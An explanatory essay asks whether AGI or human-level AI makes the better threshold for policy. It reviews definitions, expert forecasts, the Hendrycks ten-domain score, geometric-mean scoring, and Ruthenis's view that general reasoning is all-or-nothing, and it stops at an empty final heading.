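# Whether AGI is a better threshold than human-level AI, and whether general reasoning comes in degrees

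## Human-level AI, AGI and what a threshold is for

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people across the tasks people do. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can reason and learn across unfamiliar domains, whether or not it matches people at everything. Forecasters, companies and governments use both terms as thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which they expect AI's risks and effects, or their own duties, to change. The AGI threshold depends on general reasoning, the ability to solve kinds of problems that nobody specifically built or trained the system to solve.

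Many writers treat AGI and human-level AI as the same thing. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use AGI primarily to mean "human-level general capability" in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, their survey of the forecasting field for RAND, a policy research organisation. Newspapers tend to do the same. The Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘AGI has arrived’* explains AGI as the point where AI performs intellectual tasks at least as well as a human.

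"Human-level" is also vague unless someone specifies which humans and which tasks. Sarma and colleagues list definitions based on the performance of a typical worker in most professions, a well-educated adult across the core areas of cognition, or the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. The choice can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. They attribute the gap partly to the way the surveyors framed the question and partly to economic deployment, which they think full automation requires. The gap is still odd, since a machine that outperforms people at every task should be able to do their jobs. Forecasts have changed a lot since then, but a 69-year gap between two readings of "as good as people" shows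 how much the wording can matter.

### Generality and performance

Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, separates two dimensions that discussions of AGI often conflate. Generality is how wide a range of tasks a system can handle, and performance is how well it does a given task. Musser illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator and the first large language models. The calculator is far better at arithmetic than any person but can do almost nothing else. The language models, programs that learned from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, were barely articulate, yet a user could ask them about nearly anything. Researchers at Google DeepMind made the same distinction in their "Levels of AGI" framework, one of many proposals that the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reviews.

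Human-level AI, on this view, has to be high on both dimensions, while AGI needs only breadth. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, accepts that AGI by this standard already exists. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he tells Musser. In 2023, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already written that AGI was here, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Predicting the next word takes both grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, and Agüera y Arcas thinks a system that masters the task can go on to an open-ended set of others.

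Joscha Bach, who belonged to the early AGI research community, does not think today's models are general enough to count as AGI. He thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the whole internet or use vast amounts of computing power to answer a simple query. The two men disagree about whether AGI has arrived, but neither judges this by whether a machine matches people at everything. Bach's objection is about how efficiently the models learn, which is closer to the attempts to define generalisation from first principles.

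### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems at least as complex and fast as the human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and be used wherever industry or an army would otherwise need a human mind. The term caught on only in the early 2000s, when the researcher Ben Goertzel was looking for a title for a book about machines that could think broadly. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence".

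The name "AGI" set the work of Goertzel and his circle apart from the narrow systems of the time, which worked in one domain each. It was also a small act of defiance. Goertzel tells Musser that during the slump in AI research in the 1990s, if you talked about building real thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase". His circle attached no special importance to the human level, which he calls "an arbitrary point", and expected machines to pass it.

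Musser says the term's meaning later drifted as business leaders took it over and generality became merged with superhuman intelligence. That fairly describes what happened to Goertzel's usage, but Gubrud's definition already mentioned the human brain, so the comparison with people is as old as the phrase itself. Legg's recent work shows how easily AGI and human-level AI are conflated. Chan, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), including Legg, write of building "human-level artificial general intelligence" and soon after of a "post-AGI world", where "AGI" alone is taken to mean human-level AGI.

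### Why anyone wants a threshold, and what makes a good one

People want a threshold for AI because they have to make some decisions in advance. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to set concrete triggers for revisiting their plans, such as when AI systems can finish multiweek software projects on their own or have substantially automated more than half of AI research. The choice of trigger matters. In war games that RAND researchers reported on in 2025, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with their definition of AGI and with how much warning they believed they had.

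These planners care about an outcome, such as a wave of cyberattacks or a sudden acceleration of research. AGI and human-level AI are proxies for it, which people watch because they think they go along with the outcome. The voting age is a familiar proxy. Legislators want voters with mature judgement, and turning eighteen is neither necessary for that (some sixteen-year-olds have it) nor sufficient (some forty-year-olds do not). They use age anyway because it is easy to check.

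A proxy for AI can fail in the same ways, with higher stakes. If crossing the threshold is necessary for an outcome, people can relax about that outcome while AI falls short. If it isn't necessary, they may be falsely reassured, and the outcome may happen without warning. If crossing the threshold is sufficient for the outcome, the alarm is always worth heeding, but otherwise some alarms will be false. A threshold that people recognise only in hindsight is useless for preparation, however closely it is connected to the outcome.

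Human level is a poor necessary condition because people have many abilities that no feared or hoped-for outcome requires, such as a special knack for recognising faces. A system could lack several of these and still speed up AI research or break into a power company's network, so anyone who waits for it to match people at everything may wait too long. Sarma and colleagues similarly say that dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology or persuasion may arrive before AGI under any of the definitions they list.

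Comparing AI with humans also becomes less useful as AI improves. When machines were worse than people at nearly everything, how far they were from human level roughly indicated how far they were from most other milestones. Current systems are far better than people at some things and far worse at others, so an overall comparison is a poor guide to whether they have the particular mix of skills required for a given outcome.

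Reaching human level may also not be enough to accelerate AI research dramatically. An AI researcher exactly as good as a human one would add about as much as one more colleague. A dramatic acceleration would have to come from the advantages AI already has over people: speed, low running costs, the ability to be copied, and more knowledge than any individual holds. Even then, progress might stall because of a shortage of chips or a problem that researchers of that ability cannot solve. Neither threshold seems to help much with a few questions, such as whether an AI can suffer, since most people already extend moral concern to animals with far less intellectual ability than humans.

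AGI is easier to defend as a threshold than human-level AI. It leaves out incidental human skills and keeps the ability that lets people move into new fields, which is a better candidate for what makes them powerful. But two doubts remain. First, general reasoning may also be unnecessary for many of the capabilities that matter, even if it is one route to them. Chess programs beat the best grandmasters by searching enormous numbers of positions, quite possibly with a poorer feel for the game. Second, general reasoning may come in degrees. A system might then generalise well enough to bring about some outcome while still failing on other kinds of unfamiliar problem, and there may be no single moment when AGI arrives.

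### Seeing the threshold in time

When a threshold is crossed depends on what it is meant to detect. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the point when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its deployment in products and its measurable effects on society. The lags between these stages can be long. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after adoption, though software spreads faster than wiring. Policymakers can wait for effects on jobs before changing labour policy, but they need to act earlier on security, because a dangerous capability can do harm before its makers have deployed it widely. That first stage is also the hardest for outsiders to observe.

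Governments could instead set thresholds on something easier to measure, such as the computing power used to train a model. Sarma and colleagues call this attractive but crude, because computing power does not determine what a system can do, and developers can design around the limit and often keep the figures private. The economist Basil Halperin would look at the bond market. He explains to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that each extra percentage point of economic growth should add roughly a point to real interest rates, so investors who expected AI to transform the economy would push rates up. Anyone can check these rates daily, but they reflect expected growth, and a laboratory could have a very dangerous system without moving them.

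People once hoped that AGI would be obvious when it came. If machines had improved evenly, from the level of a preschooler to that of a PhD graduate, they might have met all the rival definitions at about the same time. Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, argues that AI's abilities have instead developed unevenly, so a system can meet one definition without meeting the others. She cites serious claims that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while other serious people still put it a decade or more away.

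The most prominent claims so far came in September 2026. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X, without qualification, "AGI has arrived." The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips and had invested $30 billion in the company in February.

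Neither man named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society observed a week after the launch. The Next Web reports that Brockman used OpenAI's definition, "systems generally smarter than humans", but his quoted remarks don't include that phrase. In March, Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but Roytburg notes that Huang's September post didn't mention this test. By then, Astra had done very well on a set of unfamiliar puzzles, whose makers declined to call the result AGI.

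A stated definition might not have settled much. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra edits, quotes the one OpenAI adopted years ago: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The policy writer Dean Ball had claimed that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, at least met this definition. Cotra disagreed and asked for clearer milestones. More concrete tests exist, but they tend to bring back the comparison with humans. The critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten tasks, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and laughing at the right moments in a film, which is a very human thing to ask of a general reasoner. The AGI Society reports that the two would take eight successes as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

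In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that OpenAI had at first imagined a point in time that everyone would agree on. He now thought that the model before Astra, Astra itself or the one after it would cross most people's threshold, "somewhere in there". Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared nearing AGI to nearing a region with vague boundaries. A traveller heading for the mountains can be quite sure of getting closer without being able to say which step was the first one in them.

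A different threshold did affect how OpenAI released Astra. The company's safety framework describes a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fried reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing when it saw that Astra might reach this level, and that it later judged Astra had reached it and limited the strongest of those abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

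## The case for comparing AI with people

There are good reasons to keep comparing AI with people, even if human level may be a poor warning threshold for cyberattacks. One is that humans are the only example of general intelligence that nearly everyone accepts, though a few researchers deny that even human intelligence is general. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks to humans to find out which abilities a general mind needs. Anyone working from first principles would have to guess which abilities to include.

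People are also fairly easy to measure. Psychologists have been testing human memory, reasoning and perception for more than a century, so they know roughly what an ordinary adult can do. AGI, in the sense of general reasoning, has no comparable measure, and the AGI Society concedes that no empirical test for it is generally accepted.

The economic effects of AI also depend on how it compares with people. Employers care whether a program does a job for less than a person would, not whether it reasons generally. Once machines can do that across most jobs, wages, tax revenues and workers' bargaining power will all change, however the machines do the work. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, makes much the same point, that the social consequences would be profound if machines did every task more cost-effectively than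 people. A human-level threshold is therefore very close to a direct measure of what matters for these effects.

Finally, people understand the comparison, or feel that they do. Voters can picture a machine doing their job, even if few could explain generalisation across unfamiliar domains. After OpenAI launched Astra, specialists who spoke to Information Age for *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) measured it against the company's own human-based definition of AGI, and the AI researcher Toby Walsh pointed to trivial things that an eight-year-old can do.

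### Most work, every task or ten abilities

OpenAI adopted that definition in its April 2018 charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered. The definition requires only "most economically valuable work", so a machine that can't cut hair could still qualify. The systems must also be "highly autonomous", which seems to rule out a tool that needs a person to steer it.

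In its charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that rival and start helping it, typically once the rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Outsiders can hold OpenAI to this promise only if they can tell how close AGI is, and the charter doesn't specify which work counts toward the threshold or how to test it. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also used a financial definition, an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has generated billions without being generally intelligent.

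Surveys of experts usually ask about "high-level machine intelligence", but they have defined it in different ways. In a questionnaire from 2012 and 2013, reproduced in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used a fairly mild definition, a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human." They asked separately how soon afterwards machines would surpass every human in most professions. Grace and colleagues used a much stricter definition in 2017, requiring that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers."

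*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a later survey in the same series, kept the higher bar. It told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider only whether the machines were feasible, not whether anyone would adopt them. The median forecast was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey, and respondents gave a 10% chance by 2027. More recently, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reported a median of 2030 among its own forecasters, but it defined the term as AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task, which leaves out physical work and the requirement to be cheaper. It's hard to say how much of the seventeen-year difference comes from progress, how much from the choice of forecasters and how much from the easier definition.

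Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI without reference to the economy, as an AI with at least the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. They provide a test, but say explicitly that its score doesn't directly predict automation. The charter and the surveys are about replacing human work, but they don't include a test. This somewhat weakens the case for human level, because no one version of it has both advantages.

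### How Hendrycks and colleagues score a machine

The framework by Hendrycks and colleagues adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built by analysing which test scores tend to go together. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the theory's three layers: general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. One standard list has sixteen broad abilities. The framework leaves out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and makes ten domains from the rest, each worth ten points out of 100.

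| Domain | One of the example tasks | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
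| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a novel draft seen yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe each ability, give examples only to illustrate the tasks, and let evaluators use the best tests available at the time. They do this partly because companies sometimes train their models on material very close to a known test, and they recommend rephrasing questions to catch this. Because evaluators choose the tests, two careful graders could give the same model different totals.

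GPT-5's biggest failure was in long-term memory storage. It didn't keep learning after its training ended, so it couldn't build up experience from one session to the next as an employee does. Users can partly compensate for this by giving a model a huge amount of text at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they fail on work that needs weeks of accumulated context.

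The rise from 27 to 57 also combines gains in different abilities. Ten of the thirty extra points came from seeing and hearing, which GPT-4 couldn't do at all in this assessment, and seven came from on-the-spot reasoning. The reasoning score may also partly measure visual perception. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they got the problems as text descriptions. A model that fails a visual puzzle may have reasoned correctly about a picture it misread.

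No one seems to have published a score for a 2026 model. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and *A minimal dynamical model*, from November, still took its machine scores from their original table. So the most developed test of human level has no figure for Astra or any of its current rivals. Khoja, who helped to write the definition, had put the chance of a public model scoring above 95 at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. When he later reshared the essay he wrote with Hiscott, he said the latest models had made him more confident in this forecast. Google DeepMind has its own framework of ten human faculties, but *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), which announced it in March, also launched a hackathon to build the tests it needs.

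A high score wouldn't necessarily show general reasoning either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of AGI definitions, supports fixing the ten domains in advance because it prevents developers from choosing the ones where their systems do best. But it points out that covering many domains is different from coping with new conditions. Only on-the-spot reasoning is specifically about novel problems, and it accounts for ten points, so a system with none of it could in theory score 90.

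### What an average hides

Adding up scores across domains lets strength in one make up for weakness in another. Suppose system A scores 57 out of 100 in all ten domains, while system B scores 100 in five and 14 in the other five. Both average 57, which hides B's weakness in half the domains.

The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, separates them. A still gets 57, but B gets only about 37, because low scores pull down a product much more than they pull down a sum.

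Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes replacing the ordinary average with a measure that penalises gaps in this way. The measure draws on a family of averages, each calculated by raising every score to a power *p*, averaging the results, and raising that average to the power 1/*p*. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average, and as *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, which gives B about 25, and as *p* falls further the result approaches B's weakest score, 14. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure, A still scores 57 and B scores about 39.

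GPT-5 drops from 58 to 24 and GPT-4 from 27 to 7. (The 58 comes from an earlier version of the Hendrycks table.) These numbers need some care because GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, and a single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. If the replacement were one point out of 100, the mean would be about 39. A good part of the penalty therefore depends on the number chosen to replace zero.

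Fourati also notes that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, because the 24 and the puzzle scores measure different things on different scales, and there's no particular reason they should agree.

The more serious argument is about bottlenecks. Fourati points out that human abilities depend on one another, for example reasoning on working memory, and that extremely uneven abilities in people tend to go with impairment. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

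But not every gap is a bottleneck. Someone deaf from birth might score close to zero on auditory processing, which would sharply lower her geometric mean, though nobody would doubt her general intelligence. How much a weakness matters depends on the task and on whether something else can make up for it, and no formula can capture that in advance. The stricter measure may even be worse for setting a threshold, because a system like B could transform five fields while scoring in the thirties.

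### Which human?

Another difficulty is that people's abilities differ enormously. The essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* attacks definitions under which AGI must do anything that any human can do. Because "any human" includes Einstein, the machine would have to match the best person in every field, which no person can do. The essay instead proposes "strong AGI" for a system that can do everything an average person can do on a computer, and "weak AGI" for one with human-level reasoning that may lack things like long-term memory. It would class a system that matches the very best humans as superintelligent.

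One commenter disagreed, arguing that most people can't do the things that make humanity interesting and that the dangers long associated with AGI never came from average ability. The author answered that the people who wrote about those dangers had mostly meant superintelligence. Both have a point. AI should be compared with typical workers if the worry is mass unemployment, and with good AI researchers if the worry is a sudden acceleration of AI research.

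Even the average person is a tricky standard. Another commenter observed that most people don't know the rules of chess, yet we would expect an AGI to play a passable game. The suggested fix was to compare AI with the median human after a month's training in each task. I think this is the best version of the human standard because it measures how well a system learns.

 It also moves the definition towards general reasoning, since the machine no longer has to know everything at the start.

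Hendrycks and colleagues choose the well-educated adult as their standard, which sounds like a college graduate. But they explain that a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered every domain they test, so plenty of graduates would presumably fall short. Despite this objection, people can use "human level" as a threshold, but they have to say which level they mean, because the phrase covers several that AI may reach years apart.

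### Faces, rhythm and other human specialities

Evolution also gave people some specialised abilities. They are good at recognising faces, and they learn language easily, probably in large part because of their genes. Languages have also adapted to human learners. An AI without these abilities might look less general than it is.

Some of the scoring is open to this criticism. Keeping a beat, judging simple musical patterns and moving a mouse pointer quickly are worth one point each. Defenders can reply that these are only a few points out of 100, and that Hendrycks and colleagues already excluded motor skills and touch. They can also say that human specialities matter for human work. For example, a nurse or a sales assistant needs to read faces. That is a good answer if the threshold is supposed to detect when AI replaces workers, but it doesn't help if the concern is a system that designs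 pathogens.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A person who knows a lot of chemistry has probably shown some ability to learn, whereas a language model may know it because its training data contained thousands of chemistry textbooks. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes evidence that language models' rankings on human psychological tests didn't match their behavior on related practical tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. Those tests are very different from tests of mathematics or memory, but the results show that even a test long used on people needs checking before anyone relies on it for machines.

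### Systems that never catch up everywhere

The most damaging objection concerns the unevenness of current AI, often called its jagged profile. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) contrasts gold-medal performance at the mathematics olympiad with unreliable reading of clocks. Astra is also uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automated work, according to figures from OpenAI that the AGI Society collected. A system like this might stay below human level in some respect indefinitely and still change the world.

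Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, so their definition of AGI can't serve as a general warning. The list includes AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen, AI that can attack critical infrastructure and AI that can carry out all AI research without human help.

Defenders of the human-level threshold can answer that gaps in a system's abilities limit what it can replace. A brilliant mathematician who forgot everything overnight would struggle in most jobs, and employers would have to keep other people to supply the missing memory. The charter's "most economically valuable work" handles this better than the surveys' "every task", because a system could meet it despite some permanent weaknesses. The comparison with people therefore remains useful for employment even when AI's abilities are uneven. It is much less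 useful for assessing the risk of an attack on a power grid, where the attacker may need only a few of the abilities on the list.

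## The case that general reasoning is all or nothing

AGI would be a much cleaner threshold than human level if a system either had general reasoning or lacked it. There would then be a definite moment when AGI arrived, however uneven the system's other abilities were. Ruthenis (2023) gives the fullest argument for this all-or-nothing view in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, where he writes, "A system is either an AGI, or it isn't, with nothing in-between."

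Thane Ruthenis writes about alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. He thinks an AGI would work fundamentally differently from any earlier system, so safety methods that worked on those systems would fail. In 2023 he also thought that nothing short of AGI could transform the world. If he was right on both counts, AGI would be an excellent threshold, because AI couldn't transform the world before reaching it and the earlier safety methods would stop working once it did.

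### Two analogies

Ruthenis first compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness, a property of sets of rules for processing data. A set of rules is Turing-complete if, given unlimited time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any computer could. Ordinary programming languages are Turing-complete, but a calculator that can only add, subtract, multiply and divide isn't, even with a faster chip. Every Turing-complete system can simulate every other, so a sharp line separates these systems from the rest.

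His other analogy is with probability theory. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, whom Ruthenis cites, derived the ordinary rules of probability from a few modest requirements for expressing the strength of beliefs as numbers, such as reaching the same answer by every valid route. Ruthenis takes this as a sign that there may be only one right way to do some kinds of thinking.

These examples show that an important ability can be all or nothing, and that logic sometimes leaves only one way to get something right, but they don't show that general reasoning is like this. Probability may even suggest the opposite, since people follow its rules to different degrees, and one weather forecaster can be slightly better at it than another.

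### From people to every possible agent

Ruthenis argues that people are universal in something like Turing's sense. They can imagine any mathematical object, and they can bundle many details into one simpler idea, such as treating a series of chess moves as a strategy or a mass of traders as a market. The new ideas follow their own rules (a ball behaves differently from the particles in it), but people can master those too. If mathematics can describe everything in the universe, people can in principle understand any system. Some systems are too complicated to hold in mind, but he considers this a merely quantitative limit, which pen and paper may overcome.

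He then argues that any capable agent needs the same ability. An agent is part of the world, so it can't fit the whole world inside its mind and has to rely on simplified models. It can't know what it will have to model next, whether chemistry or geopolitics, so it must be able to model anything. He concludes that every generally capable agent must be general in exactly the way humans are.

For Ruthenis, a general reasoner can also use the new ideas it forms to reach a goal without practising first. For example, someone who has forgotten tic-tac-toe might hear the rules and have an hour to prepare for an opponent who moves at random. She could work out that the centre is a good square before playing even an imaginary game.

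The claim about pen and paper shows only that people can imitate any computer, since a patient person could work through any program by hand. They might not understand the result. A clerk could do all the arithmetic a language model uses to translate Finnish without learning any Finnish. Ruthenis adds that nobody has yet found anything humans can't model. One commenter answered, "We don't know what we don't know," and people might indeed mistake a system they couldn't understand for noise.

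The claim about agents is wrong as stated. A bee lives in a world far larger than its mind and does well without being able to model most of it. An agent needs only enough flexibility to handle the surprises it will meet, and some agents meet many more than others.

### A mechanism that forms before its effects show

Ruthenis doesn't expect AGI to be powerful as soon as it exists. He thinks the mechanism for general reasoning forms first and its effects become visible later. He points out that humans hunted and gathered for thousands of years before they started civilisations, although their brains had already reached modern size.

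Several things could hold a new AGI back. Its general-reasoning component might have little computing power or rarely be used. Learned habits might override that component, as instincts sometimes override people's decisions. The system might also not yet be skilled at directing its general reasoning. This "weak" AGI would still do nearly everything with specialised routines, so from the outside it would look like a very capable system without general reasoning.

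Ruthenis doubts that researchers could study a weak AGI while it was still fairly safe. They would mostly learn about the specialised routines, since those would control most of its behaviour, and methods based on them would fail once the general component took over. The weak stage might also last only a few steps of training, because language models are already extremely capable without (in his view) any general reasoning, and a model that acquired it might have far more computing power than it needed. He also thinks researchers would need much better tools for examining a model's internal workings to recognise a weak AGI when they had one.

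The delay protects his theory from an obvious objection, that AI has improved fairly smoothly. But it makes AGI much less useful as a threshold, because people might notice they had crossed it only when it was too late to prepare. It also makes the theory hard to test, because a clumsy model could be a weak AGI or no AGI at all, and steady improvement could mean that a hidden mechanism was slowly gaining control.

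### Language models as stores of learned patterns

Ruthenis gives the example of a model that reads "vulpnftj = -1" and then completes "3 + vulpnftj =" with 2, although "vulpnftj" almost certainly never appeared as a variable in its training data. He thinks this apparent learning is very unimpressive, because the model may already have an arithmetic routine with blanks for a variable's name and value, and only need to fill them in.

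He suggests that language models do everything this way. Above the routine for arithmetic there might be one for equations in general, and above that one for mathematical reasoning, with similar trees for physics or philosophy. Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, which is stored knowledge and skill, from fluid intelligence, the ability to work out something new. On his account, language models have an enormous amount of crystallised intelligence but no fluid intelligence, because they can't build new routines beyond those they got from training.

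Filling in blanks can be enough to handle many new tasks. A model that has mastered a hundred board games, for example, may manage the next one because it resembles some of the others. Ruthenis accepts that enough routines would eventually add up to full general intelligence, but he thinks this may be an extremely inefficient way to get there. In 2023 he gave a less than 2% chance that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had fluid intelligence.

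The story is convincing for "vulpnftj" but less so for the more general routines higher up the tree. A routine for "mathematical reasoning" that could adapt to any new problem would be a general ability in mathematics. People also solve new equations by fitting them to methods they know. If the difference is how far someone can go beyond familiar methods, it seems to be a matter of degree. One commenter therefore predicted that good tests would show modest fluid intelligence in existing models, and that it would grow more or less continuously.

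### What the results of 2025 and 2026 changed

In 2023 Ruthenis counted the absence of scientific breakthroughs as evidence that language models weren't general. In *A Bear Case* (2025), he still expected reports of AI models innovating on their own to turn out misleading or cherry-picked. He made an exception for mathematics, writing that if AI solved it, that "might invalidate the rest of my predictions."

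By October 2025 he had a fuller account of how AI might do mathematics. In *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers*, he argued that it could automate formal mathematics without general reasoning. Human mathematicians often have to invent something because they can hold only a few ideas in mind and know only part of the literature, whereas a model can hold far more and may retrieve an obscure theorem that fits. He gave a 5% chance that the best models were already general, a 10% chance that language models would suddenly become general, and an 85% chance that they never would.

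AI models then made some of the discoveries whose absence he had noted in 2023. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be one unit apart, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes it as simple to explain and mathematically deep. GPT-5.4 Pro solved another Erdős problem, a 60-year-old one, from a single prompt. It seems to have used a totally new method for problems of that kind, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told Nature that only a year earlier people had thought language models might never "go beyond their training data".

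None of this persuaded Ruthenis that the models were general. By mid-September 2026, he was calling all AI mathematics so far "conceptually stale" in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, including an OpenAI model's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, even though the problem carried a million-dollar prize. He regards these results as counterexamples and other constructions that took enormous labour but combined known pieces in predictable ways. A commenter suggested that when the best mathematicians do great work, their colleagues have to learn new ways of thinking to follow it, whereas people with the right background can follow the AI's work immediately.

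Ruthenis had explained in 2025 how AI could do mathematics without general reasoning, so this isn't just an excuse after the fact. The counterexample to Erdős's conjecture fits his description well. The GPT-5.4 Pro solution fits it less well, if its method really is new. He could reply that the model combined known ideas from distant fields, a possibility he had raised in 2023. But one could say the same of many human discoveries, and he admits that his distinction between new and stale ideas probably isn't the fundamental one.

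He has changed his mind about how much AI can do without general reasoning. In 2023 he thought that systems short of AGI lacked "truly transformative capabilities". He now thinks the existing approach can produce superhuman hacking, potentially enough for a global disaster, and a technology that might rival the industrial revolution. He still doubts that it will lead to runaway progress in every field. This change matters more for choosing a threshold than his verdict on language models, because if AI can cause a global disaster without general reasoning, the absence of AGI doesn't mean we are safe.

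The two parts of his current view are compatible because he defines general reasoning by what goes on inside a system. In a comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), he imagined a flowchart that gave the right response to every possible sequence of observations. An infinitely large one would behave exactly like an AGI, but he wouldn't count it as one. A finite flowchart would only approximate AGI, and the smaller it was, the worse the approximation.

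He thinks the same of Cyc, a project to build AI by writing down facts and rules, which reached 30 million entries at a cost of $200 million. He considers language models a far more efficient version of that project and sees no reason to think they are on a "sliding scale" to general intelligence. But approximations vary in quality, and a good enough one could break into a power company or replace an accountant, however it worked internally.

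### Is the bar very low?

In a comment on Ruthenis's 2023 essay, cfoster0 pointed out that Turing-completeness is an extremely low bar. A computer with only one type of instruction can be Turing-complete. Rule 110 is also Turing-complete, though it only updates a row of black and white cells, with each cell's next colour depending on its own colour and its two neighbours'. If general reasoning has a similarly low threshold, AI may have crossed it long ago, perhaps with the neural networks of 1995. Nearly all the progress that people care about would then have happened after that.

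Ruthenis answered that Turing-completeness is only one ingredient, and that a general reasoner also needs a way of planning that can use any new idea it forms. If the networks of 1995 could have learned such a simple and useful method, he argued, programmers would have discovered it and put it in everything. But as cfoster0 replied, a universal method need not be useful. AIXI, a theoretical agent, is extremely general because it plans with every computable model of its surroundings, but practical approximations of it haven't brought comparable improvements.

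They also disagreed about why people can understand other animals. Ruthenis thinks that without general intelligence, people would find some animals incomprehensible. They might watch an octopus do something that worked and have no idea why it worked. People can usually figure it out, which he takes as a sign that human understanding has no fixed boundary. According to cfoster0, other animals were as mysterious to humans as they were to each other until language and culture let people pool what they learned over generations.

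Language and culture would explain the human lead without a special mechanism. Ruthenis replies that they depend on the mechanism, since a mind has to be able to use the new ideas that other people pass on. Another commenter asked why so few species have even a simple culture if no special ability is necessary. Humans may have needed some initial advantage, but it might have been modest, such as hands well suited to tools. Human history fits both theories, so it is weak evidence for either.

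### Universality with limited time and memory

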